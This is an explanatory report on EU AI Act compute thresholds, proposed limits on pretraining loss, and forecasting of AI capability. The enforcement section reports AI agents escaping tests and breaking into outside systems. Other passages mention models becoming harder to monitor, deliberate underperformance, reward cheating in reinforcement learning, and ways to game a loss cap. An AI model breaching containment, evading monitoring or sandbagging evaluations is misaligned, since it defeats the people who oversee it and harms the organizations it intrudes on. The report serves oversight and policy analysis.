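| Total | | about 1.1 × 10^25 |

Halden is now over the threshold and has to notify the Commission. Reinforcement learning adds to the compute total in a similar way, because the model generates many attempts for each thing it learns. The more compute a developer uses at this stage, the less accurate the simple formula is.

The formula can also overstate compute if the full parameter count is entered, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses this difficulty with complex designs and calls for standard methods. In the meantime, the Commission accepts any estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. Halden's true total could then be from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25, and the threshold applies to the best estimate.

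The Commission does not count compute used for testing the model or for failed experiments, even if staff learn from them. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's output, it does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Halden could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, distil it into a small one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and stay under the threshold by putting only the small one on the European market. Aguirre's proposed rules would also count the large model's training compute.

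*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways around a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs. The Commission's rules address some of these by counting the compute a company uses for its own fine-tuning and the compute behind any existing model whose parameters it builds into a new one. Companies can still get around the threshold through distillation or by using more compute at run time.

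### How well compute stands in for capability

Even a perfect count of operations would become less informative about capability each year, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model that would have needed 6 × 10^25 a year earlier. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, as Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, both at the estimated sixfold rate and at half that rate.

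| Date | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | Efficiency grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, training a model as good as those the lawmakers had in mind would now take less compute than even the 10^23 FLOP threshold the Commission uses for general-purpose AI. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they extend one average rate over three years and some improvements may only work in large training runs.

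 The direction is clear at either rate.

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Those Claude models therefore used less than about five times as much compute as GPT-4, which got 1% on the competition mathematics problems in Epoch's data. Aguirre's example cap of 10^27 operations would have allowed all of them.

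The threshold also covers a growing number of models because developers keep using more compute. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. If the threshold is meant to pick out the few most advanced models of the day, as the Act's definition suggests, the Commission should raise it. Holding AI below a fixed level of ability would instead require the Commission to cut the threshold to about a sixth of its value every year.

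Compute thresholds are defensible as long as they only trigger duties. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) recommends compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Regulators can quantify compute and know it early, and outsiders can verify it. Mistakes are tolerable in a filter because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would force the developer to give up the model.

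Developers know early how much compute they will use because they have to plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya's copy). A compute threshold is also harder to cheat than an exam. Halden can train a model to fail an exam, but it can't undo the operations it has already performed. At the chip speed in the earlier example, using 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, and the chip supplier and the power company would both know about them.

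This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. If the sixfold rate continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 floating-point operations by running about 130 chips for 100 days, which would be much easier to hide. Officials would have to keep lowering a compute cap to hold capability at a fixed level, and each lower cap would be harder to enforce.

Training compute may be hard to hide, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked the reported figures. Kaplan noted that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

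### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 lets it adopt a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. At the sixfold annual rate, algorithms become more than 50% more efficient in the first three months.

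The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, when the consolidated text of the AI Act still set the threshold at 10^25. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that month, did not change the threshold either. An internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

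*Recital 111* of the AI Act calls 10^25 floating-point operations an "initial threshold" that should change with algorithms and hardware, and says that capability benchmarks should supplement it. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold regularly, with expert groups helping to decide when to change it.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has looked for benchmarks. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it and the AI Office ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most relevant to a cap. It proposes testing each model on a set of benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, and combining the results into one weighted score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a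 statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most.

A model would have high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as well as a chosen reference model. Suppose there were four equally weighted benchmarks, and the reference model scored 75%, 50%, 75% and 90%, an average of 72.5%. A model that scored 70%, 60%, 80% and 88% would average 74.5% and fall under the stricter rules, even though it did worse on two of the benchmarks. To save money, testers could skip the full set for any model that did badly on individual benchmarks.

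Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model only for illustration and leave the real choice to the regulator. Their method therefore provides a scale but doesn't set the point on it where the danger begins. They also recommend updating the basket of benchmarks every six months, using private tests to guard against contamination, and taking measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming. The updates are essential because several of the suggested benchmarks were already easy for the best models in 2025.

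Their method also needs a finished model, or at least one that can be tested. They describe predicting capability from scaling laws as still elusive. The EU would probably have to keep using training compute for early notice even if it adopted benchmarks for the final classification.

Another of the six studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely people use a model, because a biased model can do more harm when it has more users. Wide use is a sensible reason to regulate a model, but it is unrelated to the model's capability. A study on safety benchmarks, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), proposes reserving expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

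### Who does the AI Office's science

The Office has a small scientific staff for this work. In mid-2026, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps with hacking risks, and outside contractors do some of the technical work.

The scientific panel also advises the Office on how to classify and evaluate models. The European Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms. According to the Commission, most are academics, and their expertise includes measuring compute. The members include Hobbhahn and two people who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study on which models count as general-purpose, so the people who proposed the alternatives can now press for them.

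The panel has given much of its attention so far to the incidents of 2026. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a November discussion of the panel's first areas of work, which were evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but does not mention the compute threshold.

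### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act strong enough because of these powers.

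The first cases concern agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

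The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Answering these questions doesn't require a measure of general capability. The compute threshold helps determine which companies have to answer, and the investigation then depends on ordinary evidence about what happened.

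Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

A case may depend on whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so some lawyers think the Act covers neither incident. The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of the main pretraining run and require the company to assess its risks from then on. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

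Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for pacing frontier AI models, Euronews reported in September (*Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Turning the threshold into a limit would take new legislation, which would have to make clear whether the disputed research exemption covers everything a company does before release. If it does, Halden could train a model of any size, keep it off the market and use it to speed up its own AI research without taking on any of the duties.

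## What AI companies measure in-house and propose as limits

Training compute measures only what a developer puts in. AI companies also track pretraining loss, which is one result of training. If Halden learned to reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, officials could leave a limit on loss unchanged, at least for improvements like this one in pretraining.

Outsiders could make little use of loss because companies rarely published it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record and proposed shared limits based partly on it. He wrote that publishing showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. On 4 December, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record and his reasons for not relying on loss alone.

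### How to calculate loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that really did come next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

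Suppose the text is a line of code, "return total / count", and the model gives its four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 62.5% and 80%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.47 and 0.22. Their average is the loss, 0.69, which researchers also call "log-perplexity". The perplexity is 2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

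Pachocki cares about this number because prediction is equivalent to compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to one bit per token. A model has to draw on what it has learned about programming or mathematics to predict the next line of a program or the next step of a proof. Pachocki thinks most other methods in AI use the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

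The model must not have seen the test text, so OpenAI uses its internal code, which isn't public. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes them calling this code their best test and joking that a model is its loss on that code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and has used internal code since GPT-3.5.

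For a law against building dangerous models, loss has a practical advantage over benchmarks, but only during pretraining, when a developer can measure it repeatedly and stop the run at the limit. Halden, which expected level 95 and got 108, would have noticed the problem early.

### OpenAI's loss record

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the main values, and Kaplan's reply includes the one for GPT-4.5.

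| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

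Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR. They plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against release date and fitted a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so an acceleration of this size is surprising.

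The ratio is less certain than the decimal makes it look. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gets four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend. The early rate is so small that a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. If it had been 0.016 a year instead of 0.022, the same later rate would have been almost ten times as fast. The early line also averages a big drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long flat stretch, so the ratio depends heavily on where the analysis starts.

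Critics have raised several doubts about the data. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It has about twice as many possible tokens, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its progress around 2024 was better than the record shows, and the later acceleration was smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Ord also objects that newer models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov tested that idea on publicly downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that the results differed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's models, though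 Ivanov could not test them.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then quickly scaled up with computing power it already had. gw considers this the leading explanation, and I find it persuasive. Anthropic's curve fits it fairly well. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

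The bend is also missing from Epoch AI's index and METR's MCI, as three METR researchers observed in a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's mix of progress on loss and progress on this skill may have shifted. The explanation is plausible, but METR offers it only as a hypothesis.

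### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes an industry standard that would set a first limit on AI development, with further limits to follow (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as models improve.

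He does not set the first limit at a particular loss, but he expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at METR's estimate of the recent rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. How soon such a limit would matter therefore depends heavily on whether gw is right about the acceleration.

Pachocki also named four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list.

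**Companies' figures are hard to compare.** Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 320, they report losses of 0.80 and 0.625, and the second model looks far better. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.2. As OpenAI employees replied, this kind of adjustment is easy. Correcting for differences in the code each company tests on is harder, because Halden's own code might be more repetitive than OpenAI's.

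**Loss doesn't indicate what a model can do.** According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Pachocki connects a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation and a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics. But he made those connections after the capabilities had appeared. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today. A limit in that range would be a precaution, without evidence that danger begins there.

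**Loss leaves out progress after pretraining.** Kaplan's reply is mostly about this.

Nobody knows how low loss can go. It can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of name for a variable. A model with a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code has little left to gain by this measure if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but much more if it is 0.30.

### Kaplan's reply

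Kaplan agrees with Pachocki about the danger. He writes that people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight because they are uncertain how to align it. He also welcomes the data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves each come from a test on the company's own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

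Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The examples oaoage reproduces combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. That is roughly a year of progress at the frontier if the index rises about as fast as Epoch's. Loss was an even worse measure of capability for GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, more than a year's improvement at OpenAI's old rate, yet it scored 12 points lower. A law banning models with a loss below 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

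Anthropic's models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI also acknowledges in its post that letting a model reason before answering does not reduce its loss.

Even a simple cap on loss requires that loss alone can rank models by capability, and these examples show that it can't. They are weaker evidence on whether a cap would slow progress. Ivanov estimated that effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its loss before later training, adjusted for tokenizers. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the result applies to the leading companies, progress under a cap on loss would continue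 at about 52% of its usual speed, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

Ivanov is not sure it applies. The 52% also covers a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would presumably move people and computing power to reinforcement learning, and progress there could speed up. I therefore consider half speed an optimistic estimate of what a cap on loss alone could achieve.

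Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Companies have ordinary reasons to change both, so doing so need not be cheating.

His third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he says could be "a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief. Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns the reward, which can include cheating that the scoring program misses. The cheating that METR and AISI found in their tests makes this a reasonable worry, though it doesn't show how much more dangerous the path would be. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

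### Anthropic's capability index

The scores in Kaplan's examples come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indexes, so Anthropic seems to have kept at least one of Epoch's fixed points. But Anthropic includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics among the strongest models. Todd would therefore watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding agents are more likely to speed up AI research. Private benchmarks also reduce the risk that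 a model has already seen the questions. But outsiders can't recalculate a score that depends on private tests, and a company could change the mix of tests in its own favour. A regulator could use such an index only if someone independent also had the tests.

Anthropic has used the index to check whether its progress is accelerating. Its models through Claude Opus 4.6 improved by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if Anthropic dates the acceleration from Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it dates it from the next model, Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview within weeks, scored only one point above the earlier trend.

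People can also misread the cause of a single company's trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got its large gain from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. If reinforcement learning was the cause, a pacing authority that responded to Anthropic's acceleration as evidence of self-improving AI would be mistaken.

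Kaplan proposes using several measures together, which according to oaoage cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses outside evaluators embedded in the companies, which would help with the problem of private tests. Lorica also wants AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring to get at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

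Measuring the ability to evade monitoring makes sense because Pachocki's milestone is about monitoring. A model may get better at mathematics without becoming harder to supervise, while one that can hide its reasoning may be dangerous even with modest general ability. But a limit based on several measures needs a rule for combining them. If crossing any one limit stops development, the noisiest measure will often trigger the stop. If development stops only when all the limits are crossed, a company can continue by staying under one. Averaging lets a good result on monitoring offset a very high capability score, which may or may not be what legislators want.

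### Whether a limit on loss would still help

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. Larsen and Lifland have both worked on other pacing proposals, so they are not neutral about the alternatives, but their argument does not depend on preferring those proposals.

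They worry that companies could game the measure. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because the formula would take the logarithm of zero. Auditors would notice that at once, but a less obvious trick might work better. Suppose Halden trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give the correct token a one-in-a-million chance at one position in every hundred. Each of those positions adds 13.8 to the sum, so the loss rises to about 0.89, between the losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, even though the model predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

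To catch such tricks, Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. They admit that the line between tricks and legitimate training may be unclear. A company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps, and this could unintentionally worsen their results on the standard test. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, though easy enough for someone willing to sabotage a model's performance on one dataset.

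They are also concerned about what they call overhang, progress that researchers have made but not yet used. A limit on loss leaves companies free to discover better algorithms. If a rival stole those algorithms, or if the limit ended, development could accelerate suddenly. In the worst case, a year's pause at a loss of 0.76 with research continuing at METR's recent rate would let developers reach about 0.60 in their next run. They would pass through the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities without stopping to test for them.

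Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, though. A cap on the compute that companies use for capability research leaves them with chips they could switch back to it later, and a delay before release leaves them with stronger models in-house. Larsen and colleagues argue that overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. The burst might never come, because governments could keep the limit or raise it gradually. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

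They go further than Kaplan on reinforcement learning. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite a cap on loss. This would be a serious failure, since the cap is meant to prevent that. They respond that this makes the limit incomplete rather than bad, and that companies could add limits on later training once they had a standard to build on.

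That answer depends on companies treating the limit as a first step. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a weak standard could crowd out a better one, but think the benefit of having any standard is probably larger. Zach Stein-Perlman, who is less hopeful, argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that pacing should restrict AI research itself, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The second point applies to every limit that companies promise to raise after a milestone. It is a reason to define the milestone before the limit takes effect, when companies have less to gain from a generous definition.

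Larsen and colleagues are less concerned about the other problems. They expect that a competent third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. They also think companies should slow down now for other reasons, including poor security and inadequate methods of control, so it matters little to them that nobody can connect a particular loss to a particular danger. A legislator who doubts the need to slow down now would need that connection. Larsen and colleagues' support also assumes that a reasonable third party would judge compliance, and Pachocki's post does not name one.

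### Measuring the research instead of the model

Anthropic has published figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, on human oversight of its agents and on its use of compute. These figures come closer to what worries supporters of pacing than a model's loss or index score, which can only suggest that AI might be able to take over research, because they describe how far it has done so at one company. Enforcing a limit like Larsen and Dean's would also require a breakdown of compute, because an inspector would have to distinguish research on new capabilities from safety work and from serving customers.

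The share of research that AI performs can be a misleading guide to how much AI speeds research up. Suppose Halden's researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI takes over nine tenths of the coding. AI now does 45% of the work, but the researchers still have to do the other 55%, so they can get at most about 1.8 times as much done. The real gain could be smaller, because experiments have to wait for chips. If AI later took over the remaining work, its share would rise from 45% to 100%, but the speed of research could much more than double.

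In an informal, opt-in poll, Anthropic asked staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the result was about fourfold. Anthropic warned against treating the answers as reliable, partly because people's work had changed. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require roughly a fortyfold gain in productivity. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That gain would therefore come close to a limit on the pace of AI-driven research under Greenblatt's estimate, but stay far below it under Anthropic's.

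Better access makes the figures easier to check, but it doesn't settle how to interpret them. After its October assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations had seen that evidence and were still very uncertain about what it showed overall.

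## How researchers and forecasters predict capability in advance

Most of the measurements described so far are of existing models. A ban on building models above some level of capability also needs a forecast. People who say they can predict AI progress may be predicting a planned model's loss, its test scores, or how capable the world's best models will be on some future date. Each needs its own method, and researchers have had the most success predicting loss.

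### Predicting loss from planned compute

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and extend to large ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used.

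Suppose Halden trains three small models with 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP and gets losses of 2.20, 1.40 and 1.00. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.80 and the next lowered it by 0.40. If the pattern holds, another hundredfold increase will lower it by 0.20, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will have a loss of 0.80. Further increases would bring the loss closer and closer to 0.60, which is c.

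Small errors grow when the formula is extended this far. If the third run had come out at 1.02 instead of 1.00, the prediction would have been 0.84. Different values of a, b and c can also fit the small runs almost equally well but give different predictions for the large one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches all the near-best fits for the highest predicted loss. An official would also want the lowest, because a lower loss means a stronger model.

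Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's loss on OpenAI's internal code without using any results from the run. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate but did not quantify the error.

Researchers outside the companies can test such predictions on Delphi, an open series of models that the Marin Project trained with one recipe at many sizes. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict seven larger ones. Its best method was off by 0.009 on average, and by 0.032 for the largest model, which used 333 times as much compute as the largest of the 81 runs. The Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by 0.018 on average. A standard formula that treats model size and the amount of training text separately was off by 0.149.

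That last error is large compared with the 0.15 drop in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two losses were measured on different texts, but it shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on who makes it and how.

The direction of an error also matters, because under a cap, underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake. *ArchSpace* (2026) tested a scaling law on runs that used about 130 tokens of text per parameter, while the longest run of that size used to fit the law had about 10. The law was off by only about 1%, but it predicted too high a loss every time, so the models turned out better than forecast.

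A scaling law also assumes that the developer trains the large model the same way as the small ones. If Halden finds a better algorithm after the small runs, it has to repeat them.

### From loss to test scores

Loss says little about what Halden's model could do, so an official would also want to know its test scores. OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the formula

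average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose a model with a millionth of the planned compute solves a problem in 1.8% of its attempts, and a model with a thousandth of the planned compute solves it in 13.5%. The negative natural logarithms of these pass rates are about 4 and 2, so a thousandfold increase in compute halves the value. The planned model has another thousand times more compute, so its value should be about 1, which is a pass rate of about 37%.

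OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works if small models sometimes succeed, because forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero. This seriously limits its use for a cap, since a new dangerous ability is likely to be one that smaller models lack.

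OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one task, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same. No outside body audits such predictions today.

GPT-4 was also easier to forecast than today's models. OpenAI found that its base model did as well on multiple-choice exams, on average, as the version with later training, so a forecast of the base model was close to a forecast of the product. That stopped being true with o1, which had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

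Most outsiders cannot afford to train a series of models to fit a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used about 100 public models instead. They found that a few underlying abilities could account for performance across many tests, and that model families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. They could then predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its results on simpler tests. To predict a model that nobody has built, though, a forecaster has to know how efficiently its developer uses compute, which a better algorithm would change.

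Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why scores are harder to predict than loss in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%. A larger model gives them 20% and 22%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it scores zero because it picks the wrong one.

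Researchers measured how closely benchmark scores track training compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On one set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the other choices, only about 40% of the questions passed that threshold. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation further. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability a model will assign to the wrong answers, which ordinary loss does not measure.

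### What recent score predictions achieve

Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) predicted benchmark scores directly from compute with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the models it predicted had at most 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, and it left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing.

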